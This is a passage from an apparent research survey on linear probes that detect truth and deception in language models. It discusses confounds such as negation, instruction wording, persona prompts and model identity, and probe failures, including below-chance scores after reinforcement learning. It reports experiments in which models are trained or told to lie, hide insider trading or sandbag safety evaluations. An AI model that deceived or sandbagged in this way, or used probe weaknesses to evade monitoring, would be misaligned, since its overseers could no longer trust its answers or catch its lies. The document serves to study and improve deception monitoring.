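Results on multiple-choice tests are mixed. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to predict the right option and compared them with the option the model chose. On four of five knowledge benchmarks, the probes' accuracy was between 0.6 points lower and 0.2 points higher than the model's. On TruthfulQA, the probes were about 20 points more accurate than both models. Part of that gain may not reflect knowledge, because a probe trained on one benchmark can learn what that benchmark's right answers tend to look like. In BBQ, a test of social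 bias, the right option is "undetermined" for about half the questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose it 13% to 27% of the time, and the probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. Correcting for how often the model picks each option might achieve some of this increase without a probe.

There is also good evidence that models store facts they fail to produce when asked directly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Calderon and colleagues used no probes, but they suggest that the hidden knowledge in earlier studies may be facts that the right prompt would bring out. This is a problem for the definition in *Inside-Out*,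 which requires the probe to beat every external score, because each new prompt gives another external score and Gekhman and colleagues tested three.

Chinese models that give false answers on censored topics are a more natural example of unexpressed knowledge. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt and Cywiński (2026) asked such models to classify their own answers as true or false. This detected falsehoods nearly as well as using an uncensored model, which they treated as the upper bound. Linear probes trained on unrelated data also worked, and their main advantage was that they needed less compute.

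## Truth probes and the labels that coincide with truth

A truth probe should work on any statement, whoever wrote it. Researchers usually train one on lists of true and false sentences. The labels depend on the sentences' content, so the model's success rate and a grader's mistakes can't distort them. But in a list of simple sentences, many other properties would produce the same labels as truth, and a probe trained on the list could be detecting any of them.

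### Statements with and without "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a widely used list of 6,084 sentences on six topics. For five of the topics, they took facts from a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false versions by inserting a value from another row, such as 34. For the sixth, ChatGPT wrote well-known scientific facts and then their opposites. Their classifier, the original SAPLMA, is a small neural network, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu used logistic regression. When trained on five topics and tested on the remaining one, it averaged 71% accuracy on one language model and 83% on another.

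Swapping rows is a good precaution because 34 is the right atomic number for another element, so a probe can't tell from the number alone whether the sentence is true. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% when it used sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so vocabulary and length explain little of the result. But the sentences are nearly all affirmative, so a sentence is true whenever the two things it names belong together. A probe could learn to detect that hydrogen goes with 1 and ignore what the sentence claims about them.

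Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this by adding sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained similar classifiers on LLaMA 30B and measured their accuracy on scientific facts:

| Layer (of 60) | Ordinary facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
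| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The probes did worse than chance on negated facts when their training data had no negations. Adding 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of the test sentences, brought them only slightly above chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would make the same prediction for a negated fact as for its affirmative version, so it would get only about 17% to 19% of the negated facts right. The probes did better than that, so they weren't simply ignoring "not".

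Separately from negation, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that researchers can only label sentences they can check, so every true sentence in their datasets is also verifiable, and usually widely believed. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would pass all the same tests as a probe for truth. Better data can rule out some of these alternatives, but not those that come from the labelling itself.

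### Training on opposites

Marks and Tegmark addressed the negation problem by including both affirmative and negated statements. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then t × s is +1 if the two things named in the statement belong together and −1 if they don't. This product equals t in affirmative statements, so association and truth are the same label there, but it equals −t in negated statements. If half of the true statements and half of the false ones are negated, t × s averages zero in both classes, and a difference-of-means probe puts no weight on it.

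In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, probes trained on both statements and their opposites transferred better than probes trained on only one of the two. They trained some probes only on number comparisons using both "larger" and "smaller", such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models, these probes were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two datasets share no topic and hardly any vocabulary, so this result is much stronger evidence that a probe tracks truth than a high score on held-out cities.

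The results also depended on the model and the layer. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, as you would expect if the main feature were something like association. In the 70B model, they separated along the same direction. Within the 13B model, statements about cities and their negations separated along opposite directions in early layers, then along perpendicular ones, and finally along the same direction.

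Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) give a similar account in *Truth is Universal*. According to Jayabahu (2026) in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, they found that a direction learned from affirmative statements mixes two components, one that represents truth in general and one that reverses when the statement is negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can still perform poorly in other settings, as the bare-statement probe of von Klinski and colleagues did on persona answers.

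The probability of the text is another possible confound. In Marks and Tegmark's affirmative city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability the model assigned to the statement. In the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the truth probes must have learned something other than text probability.

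Marks and Tegmark's interventions separate truth from probability less clearly. They shifted the 13B model's activations for false statements along a probe's direction and measured how far its answers moved towards those for true statements. The best truth direction moved the answers 85% of the way, and the direction of a probe trained on the probable and improbable text moved them 70%. But this test could hardly distinguish truth from probability, because it used the Spanish translations, where the two have a correlation of 0.95.

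Representing truth could plausibly help a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text where true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, it began to separate true statements from false ones linearly in its internal representations, which helped it predict the text that followed. They found a similar pattern in pretrained models.

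Such a representation may still be fragile. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that it depends on surface resemblance, because typos and paraphrases that preserve a statement's meaning make true and false statements harder to separate. The probe could be at fault, or the model itself may fail to recognise a fact in unfamiliar wording.

### Searching for truth without labels

One way to avoid the confounds that labels can introduce is to train probes without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a question's two opposite answers can't both be true. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two copies add up to 1.

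The appended word is an obvious shortcut, so CCS first normalises the activations. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, does the same for "No", and divides by the standard deviations. This removes the average difference between the two words, the T in the earlier analysis of yes/no pairs. Training then minimises

(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

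The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this objective doesn't single out truth. A probe could minimize the loss by tracking any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an odd number of letters. It would output p_yes = 1 and p_no = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for the rest. The probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller one would always be 0, so the loss would be zero, the lowest possible value. The proof shows that such a probe would be optimal, but not that training would find it or that a linear probe could compute it.

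Their experiments show that training can find such probes. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, about the sentiment of film reviews, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

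Levinstein and Herrmann had similar trouble when they used statements and their negations as the pairs. Their CCS probes were 50% to 57% accurate, and 50% is the minimum because the researcher can flip the answers in CCS. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe was mostly detecting "not". The probe behind these figures was a small neural network. Normalisation removes only the average difference between the two groups, and a network can use other differences. A later method, in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), groups the activations into clusters before normalising them, to remove other prominent features as well.

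### Perfect aliasing

Labelled probes have the same problem whenever two properties agree on every training example. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a game where both properties are known exactly. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
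|---|---|---|
| ally | 0 | 0 |
| ally | 1 | 1 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |

A researcher might train a truth probe on ally trials, where she can trust the model, and then use it to catch lies on rival trials. On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer give the same labels. Training uses only activations and labels, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted to these trials have the same weights. More ally trials wouldn't help, because the labels agree on those too.

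On rival trials, a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1, so an AUROC near 0 for truth means one near 1 for the prescribed answer. This is because the positive examples are the bit-1 trials for truth and the bit-0 trials for the prescribed answer. Each pair of a bit-1 and a bit-0 trial counts toward the label whose positive example scores higher, and a tie counts as half for each label. For instance, if the bit-1 trials score 0.2 and 0.4 and the bit-0 trials score 0.3 and 0.9, the bit-1 trial scores higher in one of the four pairs (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

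### From 0.006 to 1.000

Jayabahu trained several models to play the game by rewarding truthful answers to allies and false ones to rivals, and told others in the prompt to deceive rivals. To keep the output token from giving away the answer, each trial used a new random code, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model answered. The table gives their AUROCs for truth on rival trials at the final layer:

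| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (3 runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

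The AUROC of 0.006 is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, and another probe recovers the bit perfectly from the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that training taught Gemma to hide the truth or stop representing it. A probe trained on allies also recovered the bit perfectly at earlier layers. In one Gemma run, its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and was 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42.

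The last two rows show that the labels alone don't determine which property a probe follows. These two models gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, so the answer was false about half the time. On these trials, a probe that followed the prescribed answer would score near 0, and one that followed the model's actual answer would score about 0.5. The scores of 0.815 and 0.969 mean these probes mostly followed the truth. Both Llama models in the table answered allies perfectly, so their answers to allies didn't indicate that their probes would behave so differently.

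### Truth as an exclusive-or

The bit is the exclusive-or of the user's role (0 for ally, 1 for rival) and the prescribed answer, so it is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. A linear probe can't compute this from the two parts alone, just as it couldn't combine answer length with an appended "True" or "False". The probe's weight on the answer would have to be positive on ally trials, where an answer of 1 means the bit is 1, and negative on rival trials, where it means the bit is 0. A linear probe can therefore recover the bit for both roles only if the activation also contains the bit itself or a combination of role and answer that the model has already computed.

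The score of 1.000 doesn't quite establish this, because it covers only rival trials, where a probe could read the prescribed answer and reverse it. Jayabahu trained the mixed probes on both roles but didn't keep their scores on held-out ally trials. The cosine between the ally-only and mixed directions is some evidence against a simple reversal. It was 0.53 to 0.59 on four of the reward-trained models, and it would be −1 if the directions were exactly opposite.

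*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about tasks with two possible answers, where anyone who knows the lie also knows the truth. A probe reached 0.985 on such a task but fell to chance when the researchers trained it on honest trials and tested it on trials where the model concealed the answer. They address this by using more than two options and varying the order. With four options, knowing which false one the model will choose still leaves three that could be true.

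### Refitted and frozen probes

Refitting a probe for every condition can also make a model's representation of truth seem to disappear. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights, and compared two approaches: training a new ally-only probe for each wording, and training one probe on a reference wording and applying it unchanged to the other 14.

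On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The gap was largest for one wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so the usual check didn't distinguish them. Another wording produced almost the same rate of deception (80.3% compared with 80.5%), but its refitted probe scored 0.998.

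If a researcher refits the probe for each prompt or checkpoint, a change in the score may come from the probe, the activations or both. Freezing the probe rules it out as a source of the change, but a frozen probe can fail just because the new task is different. When Jayabahu moved mixed probes to a version of the game in which the model has to work out the bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although probes refitted to that version reached 1.000. It makes sense to report results for both frozen and refitted probes.

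### Limits of the ally/rival experiment

The mixed probes were trained on around 700 examples and the ally-only probes on around 350, and Jayabahu didn't test them with equal amounts. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels, though adding more ally trials could not have separated them.

A bigger limitation is that the prompt states the bit. The mixed probe might be reading a copy of the prompt that the model has carried forward, which would be weak evidence of what the model believes. In the version where the model has to work out the bit, it is given the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. For a Gemma model told to deceive, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the result of a computation. But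 no model lied reliably in this version. In a repeat of the Gemma experiment, the model deceived rivals on 54.5% of trials and answered allies correctly on only 73.3%.

It is also unclear whether the models use the information that the probes read. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of a reward-trained Gemma model on rival trials where the bit was 1, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. On the instructed Gemma model, varying the strength of the ally-only direction moved the share of truthful answers on such trials between 16% and 93%. The mixed direction moved it only between 37% and 52%, although the mixed probe was better at reading the truth. Even the larger effect could be a general push towards answering "1", since the intervention was the same on every trial.

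Even with these limitations, a below-chance score doesn't show that a model has lost the information about truth. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.376 for deception probes on new tasks after reinforcement learning, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.374 for prompted deception. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused either result. But a researcher who gets such a score would need to train a probe on labelled examples from the deceptive setting before concluding that the information is gone. This is a serious practical obstacle, because someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying has no such examples.

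### Models that give wrong answers to Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and makes systematic errors when it mentions Bob. On addition problems, for example, the model accepts a sum when the prompt mentions Bob only if the first digit is one too high.

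A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn either the truth or what the model is about to output, as in the ally/rival game. The two AUROCs add up to 1 on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ, but not generally, because Bob's answers aren't always the opposite of the truth. Mallen and colleagues used only the questions with differing answers for their main test of whether probes follow truth or output. On this test, an AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the truth, and 0 means it follows Bob's answers.

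Probes in the middle layers usually matched the truth, while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead, much like the ally-only probes in the game. This result is encouraging for monitoring because a researcher can choose the layer without any examples of untruthful answers. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe's margin over chance on Alice's prompts was at least 95% of the best layer's margin.

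They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

(probe AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's labels in his contexts. The best method, a logistic regression on the activations for both possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap when it was trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. In a harder test, it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. Its AUROC was 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. CCS recovered 54% of the gap, and only 15% when it was trained on all the data, although it rarely followed the model's output.

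Fine-tuning changed the answers but barely reduced how well a linear probe could recover the truth, even where late-layer probes failed to track it. With correct labels for Bob's prompts, a probe on the final layer reached 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

Most of these models were only lightly fine-tuned, by adjusting a small set of added weights, so the original knowledge may have survived more easily than under heavier training. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method's recovery on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69%. The quirky models also learned their errors from labelled examples, and nothing in that training rewarded evading a probe.

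## Deception probes: instructions, personas and model identity

A lie, unlike a mistake, is something the speaker believes to be false, so a list of true and false sentences contains no examples of lying. To get examples, researchers usually tell a model to deceive, or give it a reason to, and label its responses accordingly. But besides the model's honesty, the instruction changes the words in the prompt, which answers the model is likely to give and which answers count as obeying.

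### How an instruction becomes a label

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the main report of the Apollo Research study, compared two kinds of training data. One adapts Zou's design, in which the same factual statement follows two opposing instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes one prompt as beginning "Pretend you are an honest person" and the other as asking for a deceptive person. The experimenter writes the statement into the model's turn and leaves out its last five tokens when training the probe. A sentence about the blue whale might stop at "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false. The probe learns to tell from the remaining tokens which prompt came before them.

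Because the statement is the same in both classes, only the prompt can reveal the label. Attention carries information from the prompt into every later activation, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the word "deceptive", or the fact that the model is playing a dishonest character. Researchers hope the probe detects an intention to deceive, but the model did not choose the statement and has nobody in particular to mislead.

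The other kind of training data uses short role-play scenarios. A character has an incentive either to tell the truth or to deceive, and the probe predicts whether the reply is honest or deceptive. This is closer to real deception because the lie serves a purpose. It also gives the probe more differences it can use to separate the classes, since both the stories and the replies vary between them.

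### High scores and known failures

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on responses by Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. It transferred impressively for a probe trained on short factual sentences, but the team considered it too weak for a robust defence.

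Apollo Research also reported that the probe wrongly fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception, and on some other honest responses for no obvious reason. It fired far less on responses unrelated to deception, which suggests that it partly detects text about deception. The probe trained on role-play separated deceptive responses from honest ones in the same scenarios, but not from these unrelated responses.

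As a text-only baseline, the team gave GPT-4o the transcript and asked whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, even though the team had spent more effort refining them. The deception in these tests was therefore mostly visible in the text, so a high AUROC on them doesn't show that a probe would catch deception that a reader would miss.

The share of deceptive responses caught is less certain than the AUROC. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score. When they set the threshold using the average scores of responses, the share caught on the role-play data fell from 96% to 73.2%. *AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases. Its probe detected falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979,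 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at one that flagged 1%.

The agents in that test ran on Gemini, while the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it read their transcripts. The probe had no access to Gemini's internal state during the falsification, so its AUROC must reflect information in the text. A monitor can work this way, but the result is not evidence about what a deceptive model represents.

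The researcher who compared averaging rules on role-play and sandbagging data had earlier tested whether probes transfer between datasets in smaller models. They trained probes on three of Apollo Research's datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging), using five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On held-out examples from the same dataset, each model's probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91. Over 30 tests on datasets the probes weren't trained on, the mean AUROC was 0.468.

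The scores behind this average vary widely between pairs of datasets. The five probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273, and without them the mean is about 0.52. The small models were also given responses written by the 70B model, so the experiment doesn't contradict the original result. It does show that a high held-out score is a poor guide to transfer. On the sandbagging data, even the 1-billion-parameter model's probe reached at least 0.99, which looks more like the result of a shortcut in the dataset than of such a small model understanding deception.

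### Fifteen characters who deny the facts

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether existing probes detect falsehoods that a model produces while playing a character. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five exist in the real world (such as a flat-earther), five come from fiction or alternative history (such as a wizard from *Harry Potter*), and five are historical (such as a medieval physician). The prompts describe the character but don't specify the model's answers.

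Each persona has about 100 yes/no questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered each question twice in a short sentence, once as the persona and once as "a helpful assistant". Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the assistant was right and the persona clearly wrong, and the first author then checked every question by hand. The team kept only the questions that passed for all three models. That left 1,486 questions and, with two answers per question from each model, 8,916 responses, all on-policy.

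The same model wrote both the true and the false answers to the same questions, at similar length, which removes several of the shortcuts in older datasets. But every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a classifier given only the system prompt would have an AUROC of 1.

A probe could also use the likelihood of the answer. In 83% of pairs of Llama's responses, the true answer was more probable than the false one when each was scored under its own prompt. A probe that measured only how probable the text was would therefore rank most pairs correctly.

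To remove the first clue, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the persona's prompt, a method they call shared-persona prefill. The flat-earther prompt now comes before both "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", so a probe can't use the prompt to tell which is true. This also reverses the second clue, because the true answer is now the less likely one. It adds a third clue as well, because the true answer now goes against the role the prompt assigned, whereas before each answer suited its own prompt. A probe that relies on likelihood or obedience should score below 0.5.

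Apollo Research's instruction-trained probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 on Llama. A probe by Cooney and colleagues, which reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

Prefilling alone can't explain these drops. As a check, the team put both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, so that the false answers were prefilled. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991 and Apollo Research's probe 0.819. This version isn't a good test of a probe, because likelihood and obedience both favour the true answer, but it shows that the direction of those two clues matters more than who wrote the text.

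### Truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

Shared-persona prefill changes several factors at once, so a low score doesn't show which one caused the probe's errors. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built three smaller tests, each of which puts truth in conflict with one of these factors.

The **likelihood** test is a quiz in which false answers earn a point and true ones earn nothing. After 16 rounds, nearly all with false answers, the model assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one in all 100 test pairs.

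The **persona-belief** test describes a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with this belief, so neither answer disobeys the prompt. A probe that tracks the character's belief will score 13 higher than 42, while one that tracks the truth will do the reverse.

In the **compliance** test, the prompt includes a formatting rule that only the wrong answer follows. If the prompt requires square brackets and asks for 7 + 6, the correct answer is "(13)" and the wrong answer is "[11]". Other examples require round brackets, so bracket shape doesn't predict the label.

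The table shows the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama. It leaves out the two yes/no probes, one with a reversed sign, whose scores appear earlier. The first two rows use the same statements about cities and translations and count as two versions of one probe. DolusChat contains about 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies, in which both kinds follow the same prompt.

| Training data | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
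|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest/dishonest instructions (Apollo Research) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest/untruthful instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive (Apollo Research) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
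| "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The most striking results are in the compliance column, where most probes rank the answers almost perfectly in reverse. A probe that simply failed on an unfamiliar format would score about 0.5. The wrong answer may also be the more likely one in this test, but likelihood can't fully explain the results, because the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.141 here despite scoring perfectly when the wrong answer was more likely.

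The probes trained on DolusChat and on the statements in a chat kept their scores best under the shared persona. The system prompt doesn't predict the label in either dataset, which fits the idea that instruction labels are part of the problem. But the probe trained on Zou's instruction pairs also kept most of its score, and it resembles the Apollo Research probe that fell below chance. Those two probes differ mainly in how the researchers fitted the direction, which layer they read, and whether the prompt used the word "untruthful" or "dishonest".

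The scores also depended on the model. DolusChat scored 0.989 on the compliance test on Gemma 3 but 0.032 on Llama. On the persona-belief test, the probe trained on statements in a chat scored 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4. The training data alone therefore doesn't determine which clue a probe uses, and a result on one model may be reversed on another.

### Training on answers that disobey

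Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on statements in a chat and one added kind of example, in which the obedient answer is always false. For example, the system prompt orders the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers write both a "Yes" and a "No" reply for the model, and label "Yes" as true. In these added examples, all three models gave the obedient answer more than 99% of the probability shared by the two answers. In the rest of the training data, the user asks for a fact, so a false statement also disobeys the user. A probe that tracked obedience would therefore get one group right and the other wrong.

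On Llama, the new probe scored 0.980 with each answer under its own prompt and 0.976 under the shared persona. The true answer is more likely in the first setup and the false answer is more likely in the second, so a probe that depended heavily on likelihood could not score well in both. The false answer is also the obedient one under the shared persona, so obedience can't explain the 0.976. The probe's average over personas was at least 0.900 on each of the three models. The extra questions about chemical symbols don't explain these results, because a version that used only cities and translations did equally well.

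The perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are much weaker evidence. The researchers trained the probe to break those two confounds, so the scores mainly show that the training worked. Persona belief is a better test because the training data contains no mention of anyone's beliefs. The score on that test rose from 0.791 to 1.000.

In the same study, the probe trained on statements in a chat did better on persona answers than the one trained on bare statements, and which token the probe reads accounts for the whole gain on that dataset. Reading the bare statements at the end-of-turn marker raised the score from 0.628 to 0.900, and adding the chat format left it at 0.899.

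A probe can pass all three tests and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds remain to be found. The new probe could also have confounds of its own. It did worst on fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3 under the shared persona.

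### Whose belief makes it a lie?

The score of 0.171 could also come from a probe that does what a lie detector should do, which is to detect whether a statement contradicts the current speaker's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, so they would label a flat-earther character as lying when it says the Earth is flat. Given the character's beliefs, though, it would be lying if it said the Earth is round. A probe that detects contradictions with the speaker's belief would therefore rank the two answers in the reverse of the labeled order when both are given under the same persona.

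The persona-belief test doesn't rule this out, even though the probe passed it. In that test, the prompt describes a belief the character privately holds and explicitly leaves the answer open. A model might treat this as a fact about somebody else, but temporarily treat the beliefs of a character it is fully playing as its own.

Von Klinski and colleagues defend their definition on safety grounds. False medical advice exposes a user to the same harm whether the model is lying or playing a medieval physician. This is a good reason to want a probe that follows the assistant's beliefs, but a probe that follows the character's beliefs can still be a working lie detector. The two aims need different labels. Apollo Research's probe, with a score of 0.438, follows neither standard well.

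### Recognising the author instead of the lie

In the persona dataset, one model wrote both the true and the false answers. Other datasets combine text from several models, which creates another confound. If one model wrote the honest answers and another the deceptive ones, a classifier can succeed by recognising each model's writing style.

Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found a severe case of this in sandbagging detection. Their classifier used text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from finished text, rather than activations from the model under suspicion. It caught 89% of the sandbagging (95% interval 82% to 94%) when the evaluation mixed responses from different models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when the honest and sandbagging responses came from the same model.

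They confirmed the explanation by comparing honest responses from two different models. The classifier still separated the two groups with high accuracy, even though neither contained any deception. This check needs no deceptive examples, so any researcher who pools responses from several models can run it.

The study tested only embeddings of text, so the result doesn't show how far activation probes suffer from the same problem. A different method, which checks whether a model behaves consistently across contexts, caught 67% of sandbagging cases while flagging 5% of honest ones, so sandbagging can be detected at least some of the time.

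Model identity can become a shortcut for activation probes in two ways. If one model reads text by several authors, their writing habits affect its activations. This probably explains why the RAGTruth probe of Rathmayr and colleagues did slightly worse when they scored each author's responses separately. The problem can be worse if the activations come from different models, because two models produce different activations even for the same sentence. The risk is greatest when a researcher compares a model trained to deceive with the honest model it was made from, because any side effect of the training, such as a change in tone, then correlates with the label.

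### Why do the probes fail on new data?

Researchers disagree about the main cause of these failures. Natarajan and colleagues emphasise the wording of the instructions. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, factual statements, layer and token selection, then measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained:

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
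|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They conclude that the probes capture the intent in the prompt, and that different kinds of deception need different probes. On one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark where pressure gives models a reason to lie, AUROC rose from 0.374 with the default instructions to 0.697 with instructions about dishonesty under pressure. The mean AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689 for the default probe and 0.797 for the best specialised probe on each dataset.

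That comparison favours the specialised probes, because the researchers picked each winner by its score on the test data. The best of many probes will usually beat a single default probe, even if the differences are partly luck. When they used separate examples to pick one probe for all ten datasets, the mean rose only to 0.721. They report that experiments on synthetic data support choosing a specialised probe in advance when the type of deception is known. Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instructions on 31 models, including the two that Natarajan and colleagues used, and found no general benefit. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and of honest answers classified correctly) fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

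The 70.6% also depends on how widely the team varied each factor. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions but compared only three layers on Gemma. The figure could also have a less encouraging explanation than theirs, which is that each probe detects the particular role its prompt describes. If so, changing the description would change the probe a great deal, whether or not the model represents an intention to deceive.

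*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) attributes probe failures to training on a narrow range of styles. On Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters, its probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed under any of eight stylistic changes to the text. Training on varied styles raised the mean AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983. The models' predictive uncertainty did not explain the scores, since removing its influence changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

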